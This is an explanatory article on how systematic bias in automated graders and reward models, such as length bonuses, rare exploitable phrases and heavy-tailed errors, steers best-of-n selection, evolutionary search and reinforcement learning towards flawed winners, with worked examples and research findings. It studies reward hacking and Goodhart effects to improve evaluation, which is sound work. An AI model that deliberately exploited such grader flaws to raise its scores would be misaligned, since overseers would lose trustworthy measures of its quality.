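# How sensitive automated search results are to systematic bias in evaluators and reward signals

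## What does it mean for a search to be sensitive to its evaluator's bias?

Automated search looks for good solutions by producing many candidates and keeping those that score highest. The candidates may be written answers, computer programs, molecules or research methods. The scores come from an evaluator, such as a language model with a marking scheme, a set of software tests, or a formula that stands in for something harder to measure. The people who run the search want a candidate of high true value, meaning the quality they set out to find, but they use scores because judging true value directly thousands of times is usually impractical. If the evaluator consistently rewards something other than true value, the search may select for that instead.

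A publisher wants the best possible answer to a common medical question. One language model drafts 10,000 answers and another grades each on a scale of about 100 points. The grader is competent, but it adds half a point for every hundred words, regardless of content. The search's sensitivity to this bias is how much the winning answer, or its true value, would change if the length bonus were larger, smaller or absent.

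### Three ways to use the scores

The simplest search, best-of-n, draws n candidates once and keeps the one with the highest score. The publisher's n is 10,000, but language-model systems often use only a handful. Landesberg (2026) studied the choice among four in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*. The scores don't affect which candidates are drawn. If the longest of the 10,000 drafts is 900 words, the bonus cannot produce a 1,000-word winner, although its effect on the winner grows with the number of drafts.

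An evolutionary search removes that limit, because it builds new candidates on earlier winners. *New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers via Reinforced LLM Evolutionary Search* (2026) describes how Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve does this: it keeps a population of programs, has language models propose changes to them, scores the results and feeds the best into later generations. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) calls the evaluator a "fitness function", a term from biology. In the publisher's case, the drafting model would receive the first round's long winners as examples, so its next drafts would start out longer, and the bonus would again favour the longest of them. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) used AlphaEvolve to look for better classifiers of a model's internal activity, typically starting with a small run and investigating why results on held-out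 metrics (ones the search had not optimised) lagged behind the optimised ones. Such a lag can have causes other than bias, but it is often the first visible sign that higher scores no longer mean better quality.

A search can also use the scores to train the model that writes the candidates. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, set out the arithmetic of a common method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The model writes several responses to one prompt. GRPO subtracts the group's average score from each response's score, divides by the group's standard deviation, and makes responses with a positive result more probable. Because of the division, a small bias can have as much effect as a large one. Suppose every response in a group has the same true value and the grader makes no random errors, so that only the length bonus separates their scores. The size of the bonus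 then cancels out, and each response's training signal is how much longer it is than the average, in standard deviations. A bonus of a hundredth of a point therefore pushes the model towards length as hard as a bonus of ten points.

Many training methods also penalise the model for drifting from its starting point. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) gives the standard result that such training ends up multiplying each answer's original probability by exp(R/β), up to a constant, where R is the reward and β is the strength of the penalty. If two answers have equal quality and equal original probability, but one is a hundred words longer, the half-point bonus makes the longer one exp(0.5/β) times as likely as the shorter after training. That is about 1.6 times when β is 1 and about 148 times when β is 0.1. The grader is the same in both cases, but the selection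 pressure, meaning how strongly the search favours high scores, is greater when β is smaller.

### What a score is made of

A simple model separates the parts of a score:

S = V + bA + e

Here S is the score, V is the true value, A is a property of the candidate that has no bearing on quality, b is the number of points the evaluator adds for each unit of A, and e is random error. For the publisher, A is length in hundreds of words and b is 0.5. In *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2024) use a more general form for reward models (models trained on preference judgements to score outputs). They model the reward as an underlying reward plus a bias term that depends only on a measurable characteristic, such as length, and can follow a curve. The product bA is the straight-line case. A real evaluator will have several such terms, one for each property it wrongly rewards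 or penalises.

The length bias b can be negative or close to zero. *Judging the Judges* (2026) compared five language-model judges on pairs in which one answer was an expanded version of the other. Three clearly leaned towards the longer answer, Claude leaned towards the shorter, and GPT-4o was nearly neutral. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) found length effects in all five reward models they tested, but several of the newer models penalised long answers. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) reports very small length effects for all 21 judges on one standard benchmark, and warns against generalising beyond that setting.

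The assumption that length is irrelevant to quality can also be false. It means roughly that among answers alike in every other respect, longer ones are on average no better. This can be true even when longer answers tend to be better in the pool as a whole, because good answers often include more useful material. In the original data of *JudgmentBench* (2026), the longer output was also the better one in 99.3% of human comparisons, and even an experiment that reversed the lengths could not cleanly separate length bias from substance. Subtracting a length bonus from such scores may therefore also remove credit for quality.

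*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) defines random noise, here e, as error that is independent of the question and the output once the correct verdict is fixed. Systematic error, here bA, is a function of the question and the output. A search can find and exploit a systematic error because the same kind of candidate triggers it each time.

The distinction also determines which errors repeated grading can reduce. If the publisher grades each answer K times and averages the scores, the variance from independent random errors falls to 1/K of its original size. The length bonus is the same in every grading, so averaging doesn't reduce it. Suppose the random error in each grading is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 4 points, and two answers are equally good, but one is 300 words longer and so gets a bonus of 1.5 points. With a single grading of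 each, the longer answer wins only about 60% of the time, because the random error is large relative to the bonus. With sixteen gradings each, it wins about 86% of the time, and with a hundred, more than 99%. Averaging makes the grader more consistent, but here that means it more consistently prefers an answer that is no better.

Averaging is still worthwhile because noise also reduces accuracy. In *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (Kwok, Li and colleagues, 2026), averaging sixteen gradings instead of using one raised the share of pairs in which the grader ranked a successful solution above a failed one from 74.7% to 77.4%. The grader still failed to do so in more than a fifth of the pairs. *OSReward* (2026), which tested judges of computer-use agents, found that rerunning a judge on the same input changed 6–9% of its verdicts.

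Averaging over different judges can remove biases that differ between them. *CyclicJudge* (Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues, 2026) splits the variance of a benchmark score into random noise, which shrinks with more data, and the judges' individual offsets. Adding test questions does not reduce these offsets, but a balanced panel of judges cancels them. The method measures each offset from the panel's average, so it cannot detect or remove a bias that every judge shares. Shared errors appear to be common. In *OSReward*, the strongest judges tended to fail on the same hard cases, and a majority vote of the top three beat the best single judge by only about a point.

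### Error rate, bias and sensitivity

Accuracy measures how often a grader gets comparisons right, while bias concerns the direction of its mistakes. Accuracy alone therefore doesn't show how far to trust a search that uses the grader. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) defines length bias as a judge's accuracy on pairs where the longer answer is right, minus its accuracy on pairs where the shorter one is right. Suppose two graders each get 80% of a balanced test set correct. One scores 80% on both kinds of pair, so its length bias is zero. The other scores 95% when the longer answer is right and 65% when the shorter one is, so its length bias is 30 points. Both graders have the same error rate, but a search that used the second would drift towards long answers.

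The same grader's error rate also changes with the test set. The same work measured a related bias towards answers that look more informative. Judges were more than 65% accurate when the wrong answer looked more informative in 32% of pairs, but only slightly above chance when it did in half of them.

Sensitivity, unlike the other two, is a property of the whole search. It depends on b, how much the candidates differ in A, how close the leading candidates are in V, and the selection pressure. A low error rate therefore does not guarantee a stable result. *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (2026) cites a proof that a judge's bias can disturb a ranking even when its accuracy is high. Similarly, in training, Egashira and colleagues found that the pattern of the errors they planted determined the outcome, rather than their overall rate.

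A shortlist of six answers makes this concrete. Random error is left out, and the bonus is half a point per hundred words.

| Answer | True value (V) | Length in words | Bonus (bA) | Score (S) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 92.0 | 200 | 1.0 | 93.0 |
| 2 | 91.5 | 400 | 2.0 | 93.5 |
| 3 | 91.0 | 700 | 3.5 | 94.5 |
| 4 | 90.8 | 300 | 1.5 | 92.3 |
| 5 | 90.1 | 800 | 4.0 | 94.1 |
| 6 | 89.1 | 600 | 3.0 | 92.1 |

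Answer 3 wins even though answer 1 is the best. If the publisher had asked for exactly 500 words and every answer had complied, the grader could add five points per hundred words, ten times the original bonus, and each answer would gain the same 25 points. The bias would not affect the ranking, so answer 1 would win.

The same cancellation occurs in real evaluations. Lamparth and colleagues note that adding a constant to the reward of every answer to a given prompt leaves the trained model unchanged. *Each Judge Its Own Yardstick* (2026) compared the strict half and the lenient half of 16 models that rate how physically realistic videos are, and the two halves agreed with human ratings almost equally well.

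When lengths can vary, a modest length bonus is enough to change the winner because the top answers are nearly tied. Answer 3 overtakes answer 1 when b times the difference in length exceeds the difference in true value. Answer 3 is five hundred words longer and one point worse, so the change comes at b = 0.2. Below 0.2 answer 1 wins, between 0.2 and 0.9 answer 3 wins, and above 0.9 answer 5 wins. Bias changes a single choice only when it crosses one of these thresholds, so doubling it from 0.3 to 0.6 has no effect.

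Real judges are also less consistent on near-ties. *FrontierFinance* (2026) had language models compare finance queries in pairs, then swapped the order of presentation. The swap reversed 28% of the judgments that the models had marked as close and 2% of those marked very clear. The overall ranking barely changed, partly because the method gave close judgments less weight. A best-of-n search lacks this protection when the close judgment is between its top two candidates.

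### Measuring the effect on the result

The simplest outcome to record is whether the winner changes. Zhu and colleagues call it a top-1 flip when one model replaces another at the top of a ranking. On MT-Bench, a set of 80 conversational questions, a single randomly drawn judge ranked a different model first than the full five-judge panel did in 51% of repeated samples. On a benchmark of mental-health conversations, the figure was 20%. However, a flip doesn't show how much quality was lost. In a pool of 10,000, the top candidates may be so close in quality that the winner changes often but its quality barely does.

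When a search keeps several candidates, as evolutionary searches do, the overlap between the k best candidates and the k highest scorers is more informative. In the table, the three best answers are 1, 2 and 3, and the three highest scorers are 3, 5 and 2, so two of the three best answers are also among the top scorers.

Comparing the winner's A with the pool's average shows what the search has selected for. In the invented example, the six answers average 500 words, the winner has 700 and the best answer has 200. In a real search, nobody knows which answer is best, and a long winner is weak evidence of bias on its own, because good answers may really be longer.

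The most important outcome is the true value lost, which is one point here. In a single choice from a fixed pool, without random error, this loss is at most b times the difference in A between the winner and the best candidate. Lengths in the table span 600 words, so the loss can be at most three points. An evolutionary search or a training run has no such fixed limit, because it can generate longer answers than any in its starting pool.

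Landesberg reports the result as recovery, which is the winner's gain in true value over a random pick, divided by the gain from a perfect choice. A random pick from the shortlist is worth 90.75 on average, so answer 3 recovers 0.25 of the possible 1.25 points, or 20%. If the full pool of 10,000 averages 70 and answer 1 is the best in it, answer 3 recovers about 95% when measured against that pool. A recovery figure is therefore hard to interpret without a description of the pool.

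In Landesberg's test, a GPT-5 judge scored four candidate answers to each of 5,000 prompts. It chose the best candidate 31.6% of the time and recovered 21.0% of the possible gain. Its scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference scores, but much of that came from agreement about which prompts drew good answers in general. Among answers to the same prompt, the correlation was 0.27.

Not all of that shortfall is due to bias. The judge gave tied scores in about two-thirds of comparisons, and ties reduce the value of the selected candidates without favouring any property. Recovery combines the effects of every kind of error. To isolate the effect of bias, an analyst has to run the selection on the same candidates with and without the bias, then compare the true value of the winners. When the grader is noisy, the winner will vary from run to run in both conditions, so the analyst has to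 compare averages over many runs.

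## How much bias does selection alone put into the winner?

When the parts of a score follow normal (bell-shaped) distributions, a short formula gives the winner's average true value and average bias for any number of candidates. An analyst can use it to compare the same search with and without the bias by calculation alone. Real scores are never exactly normal, and the departures matter most at the top of the range, where the winners are. The normal case is still the best starting point because it isolates the effect of selection.

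### The formula for the winner

Take the score S = V + bA + e, and let X be any one of its parts. If X and S are jointly normal, the average of X among candidates with a given score lies on a straight line. For each point by which a score exceeds the pool's average, X exceeds its own average by Cov(X, S)/Var(S), where the covariance measures how far the two quantities vary together. The best of n independent scores exceeds the average by sd(S) × m(n), where m(n) is the expected maximum of n draws from a standard normal distribution. Multiplying the two gives

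winner's expected excess in X = Cov(X, S) / sd(S) × m(n)

Selection pressure enters only through the factor m(n), which is about 1.03 for four candidates, 2.51 for 100, 3.85 for 10,000 and 4.86 for a million. It stays below the square root of 2 log n (logarithms here are natural unless bits are mentioned). *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) proves a more general bound of the same form. If rewards are independent and normal with standard deviation σ, no method of choosing gains more than σ√(2K) on average, where K measures how far the method's choices depart from a blind pick. For best-of-n, K is at most log n.

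Suppose the true value of drafts in a pool has a standard deviation of one point, and their lengths have a standard deviation of 100 words. The grader adds its usual half a point per hundred words, and its random error has a standard deviation of half a point. If true value, length bias and random error are independent, their variances of 1, 0.25 and 0.25 add up to a score variance of 1.5, which is a standard deviation of about 1.22. Each part's covariance with the score then equals its own variance.

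With 100 candidates, the winner exceeds the average draft by 2.05 points of true value (1/1.22 × 2.51) and 0.51 points of length bonus. With 10,000, the figures are 3.14 and 0.79, and the bonus corresponds to about 157 extra words. True value keeps rising along with the length bonus because m(n) multiplies every part of the score equally, so the winner gains four points of true value for each point of bonus, however many candidates there are.

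The formula also explains Landesberg's recovery figure. A perfect judge would gain sd(V) × m(n), so the share of that gain a real judge recovers equals the correlation between its scores and true value, whatever the number of candidates. That share is 82% in this pool. Landesberg's judge had a within-prompt correlation of 0.27 and recovered 21%, which is close to the predicted 27% for scores with so many ties.

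Changing b gives the sensitivity directly:

| Bonus per hundred words | Winner's true value, n = 100 | Winner's true value, n = 10,000 | Winner's extra length, n = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.24 | 3.44 | 0 words |
| 0.25 | 2.19 | 3.36 | 84 words |
| 0.5 | 2.05 | 3.14 | 157 words |
| 1.0 | 1.67 | 2.57 | 257 words |

A weak bias lowers the winner's true value only slightly. With 10,000 candidates, the first quarter-point of bonus lowers it by 0.08 points and the second by a further 0.22, because the variance that the bonus adds grows with the square of b. The loss from a given bias also grows slowly with the number of candidates.

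In a single draw, random error lowers the winner's true value exactly as much as a bias of the same variance. Removing either one from this pool would raise that value from 3.14 to 3.44. Averaging sixteen gradings of each draft shrinks only the random error. It raises the winner's true value to 3.42, but it also raises the winner's length bonus from 0.79 to 0.86.

### A property that few candidates have

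Many biases concern a feature that a candidate either has or lacks. Suppose that one draft in ten ends with a bulleted summary, which adds nothing to its quality, and that the grader gives these drafts a bonus of half a standard deviation. Apart from the bonus, scores follow the same normal distribution in both groups. If we compare a random draft from each group, the one with the summary wins about 64% of the time. A test on 20 or 30 such pairs could easily miss a preference of that size.

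A search magnifies the effect of the bonus. At a cut-off that 1% of plain drafts pass, 3.4% of drafts with a summary pass, so drafts with a summary make up about 27% of the survivors instead of 10%. Their share rises to about 42% at a cut-off that 0.01% of plain drafts pass, and to about 54% at one in a million. The bonus is always half a standard deviation, but it multiplies the chance of passing by more at higher cut-offs because a normal curve falls by a larger proportion with each step further into its tail.

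### Many rounds of selection

Animal and plant breeders have long used the same formula. Their breeder's equation sets the next generation's improvement equal to heritability times the selection differential. The differential is how far the chosen parents exceed the population's average in a measured trait, such as milk yield. Heritability is the share of the trait's variance that comes from genes whose effects add up and pass to offspring. If a breeder keeps one animal in n, the differential is sd(yield) × m(n), so the improvement is the variance from those genes divided by sd(yield), times m(n). This is the winner's expected excess in true value, with inherited merit as V and measured yield as S.

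In an evolutionary search, bias accumulates over rounds but random error does not, because new drafts based on a winner inherit its quality and length but not the grader's random error. Suppose that each of ten rounds produces 100 drafts, centred on the last winner and as varied as the original pool. Each round adds 2.05 points of true value and 0.51 points of length bonus, so the final winner has gained 20.5 points of true value and 5.1 points of length bonus. Its score includes only 0.51 points of random error, all from the last round.

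The four-to-one ratio also holds only if quality can improve as easily in the tenth round as in the first. But an answer can keep getting longer after it is fully correct. Once quality nears its maximum, the drafts differ mostly in length and noise, so further rounds select mainly for length.

### When more search does harm

If all the parts are jointly normal, a larger search either always raises the winner's true value or always lowers it, because the number of candidates enters only through m(n). A larger search lowers it when Cov(V, S) is negative, which happens when the bias penalizes quality more than the rest of the evaluator's score rewards it. A bias towards something bad may be too weak to do this. Suppose the bonus has a standard deviation of two points and a correlation of −0.6 with true value, with the rest of the example unchanged. Its covariance with true value is −1.2, which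 outweighs true value's variance of 1. The winner among 100 drafts then falls 0.30 points below the average draft in true value, and the winner among 10,000 falls 0.46 points below it.

Experiments with reward models have often found instead that true value rises at first and then falls. Jointly normal scores cannot produce that curve, but a rare, very large error can. For example, the same pool might have no length bonus, but one draft in a thousand might contain a phrase that makes the grader add 20 points. With ten candidates, the winner would average 1.36 points of true value above the pool average, and with 100 it would average 2.03. With 1,000, the phrase has a 63% chance of appearing, and the winner's average drops to 1.22. With 10,000, it recovers only to 1.35, because the winner is now the highest-scoring of about ten drafts that contain the phrase. Without the error, the winner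 of 10,000 would average 3.44. An audit of 200 random drafts would have an 82% chance of missing the phrase.

The recovery happens because the fault is always worth 20 points. If there are larger and larger errors, each rarer than the last, the recovery may never happen. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves conditions under which it doesn't. The title refers to Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The results depend on whether the error is heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential curve.

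Their fifth theorem concerns the candidates whose score passes a cut-off. As the cut-off rises, the average true value of these candidates returns to the average of the whole pool, so very strict selection does no better on average than a random pick. The theorem assumes that error and true value are independent, that true value has a finite average, and that its tail is sufficiently lighter than the error's. The error must also be subexponential, a slightly stronger condition than heavy-tailed, which means that a very large sum of two errors nearly always comes from one enormous error rather than two big ones.

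The sixth theorem gives the favourable case. Error and true value are again independent, and true value has a finite average and no upper limit. The error's tail must be light enough that, among errors above a large value, the fraction exceeding it by at least one more point shrinks towards zero as that value rises. Normal errors meet this condition. The average true value of the candidates that pass then grows without limit as the cut-off rises. The heavy-tailed case differs because an extreme score there most likely comes from an ordinary true value and one huge error, whereas when true value and error are both normal, it most likely comes from both being high.

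Kwa and colleagues reach similar results for training with a penalty on drift from the starting model. If the starting model's scores are heavy-tailed with a finite average, a trained model can have an arbitrarily high average score with arbitrarily little drift. For example, producing an output that scores 10,000 one extra time in every 10,000 outputs adds about a point to the average and hardly changes the model's behaviour. If true value is light-tailed, a drift this small leaves it no better than at the start. The best model under the penalty can reach any level of true value as the penalty weakens if error and true value are independent and both light-tailed, true value has no upper limit, and scores vary continuously.

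The negative result shows that such an outcome is possible, but training may not reach it. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that score and drift would both grow without limit, which could still allow true value to rise. They also looked for heavy tails in two open reward models and mostly found none. Scores from a 1.4-billion-parameter model on random text were roughly normally distributed, as were a 7-billion-parameter model's scores on 16,000 chatbot outputs. The larger model's scores on random text were ambiguous. A targeted search for high-scoring text found nothing worth exploiting. If the chatbot produced the best of this text 1% of the time, its average reward would rise by only a few hundredths of a point, and the drift would be large. These models are small and old, and a search can reach outputs that don't appear in samples of this size.

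Light-tailed error is not enough to ensure that true value keeps rising under harder selection, because in practice error and true value are rarely independent. Kwa and colleagues suspect that this dependence explains why others saw true value fall under reward models that appear light-tailed. They construct a case in which true value is standard normal and the evaluator is right on average at every level of quality. It makes errors only on candidates within one standard deviation of the average, and those errors have a standard deviation of two. At the highest cut-offs, nearly every candidate that passes is from this middle range and has a large positive error. They put the limit of the average true value at zero, but the calculation gives one, the top of the range, because better candidates within it need a smaller error to pass. In either case, average true value stops growing however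 hard the search selects, even though the evaluator has no average bias.

Selection can also do worse than choosing at random when a candidate's error depends on its true value. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) distinguishes a weak form of the law, in which over-optimising a measure does nothing for the goal, from a strong form, in which it harms the goal. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) drops the assumption that error and true value are independent, and describes a strong case in which poor candidates tend to have large errors. In a simplified version, true value V follows an exponential distribution with a mean of 1, and a candidate's error follows an exponential distribution with a mean of 1/V, so worse candidates tend to have larger errors. Among candidates with an error above 9, the average true value is 0.1,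 and it approaches zero as that threshold rises.

A publisher's bias towards length could become this kind of case. Longer drafts may be better across most of the pool, but among the very longest, the extra words may be mostly repetition. The correlation over the whole pool would still be positive, and would not show the problem among the top scorers.

### How much a safe proxy would need to contain

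Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) frame the problem in terms of information in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*. In their model, an agent fully understands its environment and picks the plan with the highest expected proxy reward. The proxy reward depends only on outcomes, and the true reward of each outcome lies between −1 and 1. They compare two uninformed baselines. One is the best plan anyone could choose without knowing the environment or the designer's goals, such as leaving an untrained robot to fall over, which is useless but harmless. The other is the result when a capable agent fully optimises a goal unrelated to the designer's. They assume the second is much worse and close to zero in value, and they call a result catastrophic if its expected true value is below a threshold between the two.

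Their first theorem has two main assumptions. The true rewards of different outcomes are independent draws from one distribution, so learning one outcome's reward reveals nothing about another's, and these rewards are independent of what the environment makes attainable. The proxy must then contain at least D/p bits of information about the true reward to stay at or above the safety threshold. Here p is the probability that a capable agent could bring about a particular outcome if it tried, averaged over environments and taken for the most attainable outcome. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence (a measure of how different two probability distributions are) between two weighted coins. One coin lands heads with probability equal to the safety threshold, and the other with probability equal to the value of optimising an unrelated goal plus half the standard deviation of that value.

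If those probabilities are 0.5 and 0.001, D is about 4 bits. With p at one in a million, a safe proxy then needs at least 4 million bits, or half a megabyte, which is less than many preference datasets hold. With p at one in a billion, it needs at least 500 megabytes. How demanding the theorem's requirement is in practice therefore depends on D and p, which nobody has measured in a real environment. Marklund and colleagues suggest that for an agent maintaining a company's software, specifying one safe outcome might take terabytes, and that a safe proxy would have to cover millions or billions of such outcomes because any one of them is unlikely to be attainable.

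It is unrealistic to assume that we can learn nothing about one outcome from another, because a person who dislikes one blackout will dislike the next. The second theorem relaxes this assumption. It sorts outcomes into known groups whose members all have the same true reward, and assumes independence only between groups. The bound keeps its form, but p is now the chance of reaching some outcome in a group. Marklund and colleagues argue that grouping helps little if outcomes in the same group are attainable under the same conditions. It would help more if a group usually contained at least one outcome that the agent could reach.

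Their third theorem shows that limited selection pressure can help. It assumes that there are finitely many plans and outcomes, and that plans which look equally good in advance sometimes turn out to differ. Then, for any positive allowance of information, however small, there is a proxy within that allowance and a level of pressure at which the agent does better than the harmless baseline. In the faulty-phrase example, the winner of 100 does better than the baseline in this way. The theorem gives no method for finding the right level, and in that example the publisher couldn't find it from the grader's scores, which only go up as selection pressure increases.

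### Why the winning score is too high

A winner's score tends to exceed its true value even when the evaluator has no bias. James Smith and Robert Winkler named this the optimizer's curse in a 2006 paper on decision analysis. In their example, quoted in *Optimizer's curse*, three alternatives each have a true value of zero, and each estimate has an independent normal error with a standard deviation of one. Each estimate is right on average, but the highest of the three averages 0.85, which is m(3). A decision-maker who takes the highest estimate at face value should therefore expect the true value to fall short by that much. With 30 options, according to *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, the expected shortfall is about two standard deviations.

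The optimizer's curse weakens when one alternative is clearly best, because that alternative can win without a lucky error. However, the effect weakens more slowly than the original paper reported. Smith and Winkler (2007), in *Correction to: "The Optimizer’s Curse"*, traced the mistake to their simulation. With true values one standard deviation apart, the expected disappointment is 0.54 rather than the 0.22 first reported, and the best alternative wins 73% of the time. With values three standard deviations apart, the expected disappointment is 0.07 and the best alternative wins 98% of the time.

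A proposed remedy is to shrink each estimate towards the average, shrinking more when the estimates are noisier. In the pool of 10,000 drafts, the winner scores 4.72 points above average, of which 3.14 are true value. The correct adjustment multiplies the score by the variance of true value divided by the variance of scores, which is two-thirds here. To calculate that fraction, the publisher would need to know how much of the variance comes from bias, but repeated gradings show only how much comes from random error. Adjusting for random error alone multiplies the score by five-sixths and gives 3.93, which is still 0.79 too high. That excess is the length bonus that selection put into the winner. Shrinking every score by the same proportion also doesn't change which draft wins.

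The same curse inflates benchmark results when developers tune a system on the questions that they later use to report its performance. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, measured this in simulations. Let H be the number of configurations that a search tries, such as different prompts, and M the number of benchmark questions. If σ is the standard deviation of a configuration's score on one question, the winner's reported accuracy is too high by an amount that grows roughly as

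σ × √(2 log H) / √M

All the simulated configurations had the same true accuracy, about 60%, and answered the same M = 500 questions. The winner's reported accuracy was too high by 1.5 percentage points when there were H = 3 configurations, by 3.1 when there were 10 and by 4.0 when there were 50. Using √(2 log H) in the formula overstates this bias. The formula predicts about 1.6 points for H = 3 and 4.3 for H = 50 if it instead uses m(H), the expected maximum of H standard normal draws, and counts only the noise that remains when the questions are shared.

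Such errors can determine which system wins a comparison. When two equally good systems each tried three configurations, the first came out ahead in 48% of trials. That share rose to 94% when the first tried fifty configurations and the second still tried three.

Zhang and colleagues correct for this by repeated splitting. They fix the list of candidate configurations when tuning ends and take a fresh set of questions. They split the questions randomly in half, use one half to set each configuration's weight, and measure the weighted result on the other. Then they repeat this with new splits and average the results. Each split uses different questions for weighting and measurement, so a lucky answer in one half gives no advantage in the other. In the simulations, the remaining error was at most 0.3 points.

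They also tested the method on real prompt tuning, with eleven open-weight models answering mathematics and law questions. Reporting the winner's score on the same data used to choose it gave figures that averaged 1.0 to 3.1 points above the reference, depending on the subject and the tuning method. Part of this gap comes from the reference, not from optimism in the winner's score. The reference assumes their own weighting rule, which is nearly even at the setting they used, so a prompt with 40% accuracy gets only slightly more weight than one with 30%. Even an unbiased estimate of the best prompt's accuracy would therefore exceed the reference. In the case with the 3.1-point gap, choosing the prompt on half of the questions and scoring it on the other half, which avoids reuse, still gave a figure 1.5 points above the reference. The simulations are better evidence of the size of the winner's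 curse, because their configurations did not differ in quality.

Fresh data works because the random errors in the two measurements are independent. If the publisher regrades the winner of 10,000, its score falls on average from 4.72 points above the pool to 3.93. The drop of 0.79 is the random error that selection had favoured. The length bonus, also 0.79, remains. Using half the benchmark to choose the winner and the other half to check it doesn't remove this bias either, because a marking scheme that favours long answers favours them in both halves.

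*Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) shows how large an error can remain after this kind of check. The paper examines methods that assign people to treatments or places. Researchers commonly train a model on past data to predict how each person would do under each option, choose the assignments with the best predictions, and then use a model to estimate the benefit. Of 55 papers that reported such benefits in *Management Science* over a decade, all but two relied on model predictions in this way. Some trained one model to choose the assignments and another, on separate data, to evaluate them.

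Bastani and colleagues prove that separate data removes the curse only if the predictions are unbiased, which they rarely are. A model that is too simple makes the same mistakes on any sample. A flexible model needs constraints to prevent overfitting. These pull its predictions towards zero where data are scarce, and this too happens in both samples. Such a model can be accurate on past data and still be wrong about the unusual assignments that an optimiser tends to select.

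One simulation of refugee placement was set up so that no assignment of refugees to cities could beat a random one. The standard method still gave an estimated employment gain of around 60%, and the gains were similarly stable when the analysis was repeated on resampled data. Published studies of real placement had reported gains of 22–75%. The simulation shows that the method can produce estimates of that size when there is no gain, but not that the published gains were false. A sound check uses actual outcomes. If past placements were random, an analyst can look at the people who happened to go where the new rule would have sent them, and weight their outcomes by how likely that placement was. After seeing the critique, the developers of one placement system produced estimates that did not depend on a model's predictions, and these showed a gain.

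## How is the bias of an automated grader measured?

A publisher who wants to know how far a length bonus shaped the winning answer first needs an estimate of b, the number of points the grader adds per hundred words. The obvious estimate is the slope of a line fitted through the scores and lengths of many answers. In the model S = V + bA + e, with random error independent of length, that slope is

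slope of S on A = b + Cov(V, A) / Var(A)

The last term is the rate at which true value itself changes with length. If longer drafts are better on average by 0.8 points per hundred words, the publisher will measure a slope of 1.3 when the real bonus is 0.5. In the publisher's shortlist of six answers, the longer ones are worse on average, so the slope is only 0.225, which understates the bonus. This often happens in shortlists chosen by score, because the bonus lets long answers qualify with lower quality. The same grader can therefore seem much more biased in the full pool than in the shortlist.

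### Rewriting an answer to change one property

An experiment avoids this problem. The publisher takes an answer, makes it longer without changing anything else, and compares the scores of the two versions. Rewriting thousands of answers requires a language model, and a model told to change one thing usually changes others too. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2025) introduces a correction for these side effects.

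In one example, a reward model gave a score of −7.6 to a film review that begins with a vowel and is full of typos. When GPT-4o rewrote the review so that it no longer began with a vowel, it also fixed the typos, and the score rose to −5.6. Comparing these two scores would wrongly suggest that starting with a vowel lowers the score by two points. GPT-4o then rewrote the new version to begin with a vowel again, and the score stayed at −5.6. Neither rewrite has typos, so comparing their scores isolates the effect of the vowel, which is zero here.

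RATE therefore compares rewritten versions only with each other. To measure the effect of length, it would calculate one of two differences for each answer:

- for a short original, score(lengthened) − score(lengthened, then shortened)
- for a long original, score(shortened, then lengthened) − score(shortened)

The average over all the answers estimates the effect of being long rather than short. To get b, the publisher would divide this by the average difference in length between the paired versions. A gap of 1.25 points over 250 words gives half a point per hundred words.

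Reber and colleagues prove that the estimate is right on average under two main assumptions. The first is that the side effects of rewriting don't depend on its direction. For example, GPT-4o must be as likely to fix typos when it lengthens an answer as when it shortens one. The second is that a side effect changes the score by the same amount whether or not the answer has the property being studied.

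The assumption about direction is doubtful for length, because a model can't lengthen or shorten an answer without adding or cutting something. If the additions are useful, RATE counts the credit they deserve as part of the length effect, which makes the bias look too large. If they are padding that makes the answer worse, a good grader will deduct points for it, and the bias will look too small. Before treating the result as b, the publisher would need a doctor to confirm that the paired versions are equally good.

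Reber and colleagues tested RATE on cases where they knew roughly what the answer should be. In reviews that began with a vowel, they put typos into a growing share of the words. RATE's estimate of the effect of starting with a vowel stayed near zero, while the estimates from a single rewrite and from a plain comparison of group averages became more and more negative. In another test, they used a classifier that detects positive reviews, whose score should not depend on length. As they increased the share of long reviews that were positive, the estimate from the plain comparison changed a great deal, the single-rewrite estimate changed slightly, and RATE's did not change.

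On real reward models, the plain comparison gave much larger length effects than RATE did. Reber and colleagues suggest that the "length bias" of reward models may be mainly an artefact of such comparisons. They also examined a reward model from the company NCSOFT, which had tried to remove length bias and other biases from an earlier model, FsfairX. By RATE's estimate, length bias fell less than it had seemed to, and the new model may have started to penalise complex answers.

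Later results suggest that the problem in FsfairX is at least partly real. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida, 2026) tested it on pairs of answers from a standard benchmark that records which one is better. FsfairX chose correctly in 95.1% of pairs where the better answer was longer, and in 77.9% where it was shorter. Two other reward models had gaps of only about a percentage point or less on the same data, which makes it less likely that FsfairX did worse just because pairs with a shorter better answer are harder.

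These figures don't show which property is responsible. FsfairX has a similar gap for paragraph breaks: 93.2% when the better answer has more of them and 75.6% when it has fewer. Long answers usually have more paragraphs, so a preference for a certain layout would look like a preference for length. That could explain why the gap is large but RATE's estimate is small, and rewriting only the layout would test it. Shinoda and colleagues instead looked for neurons whose activity tracked any of five style features, including length, and fixed that activity at its median. The length gap in FsfairX stayed at 17 points, so the neurons that track a property are not necessarily the ones that make the score depend on it.

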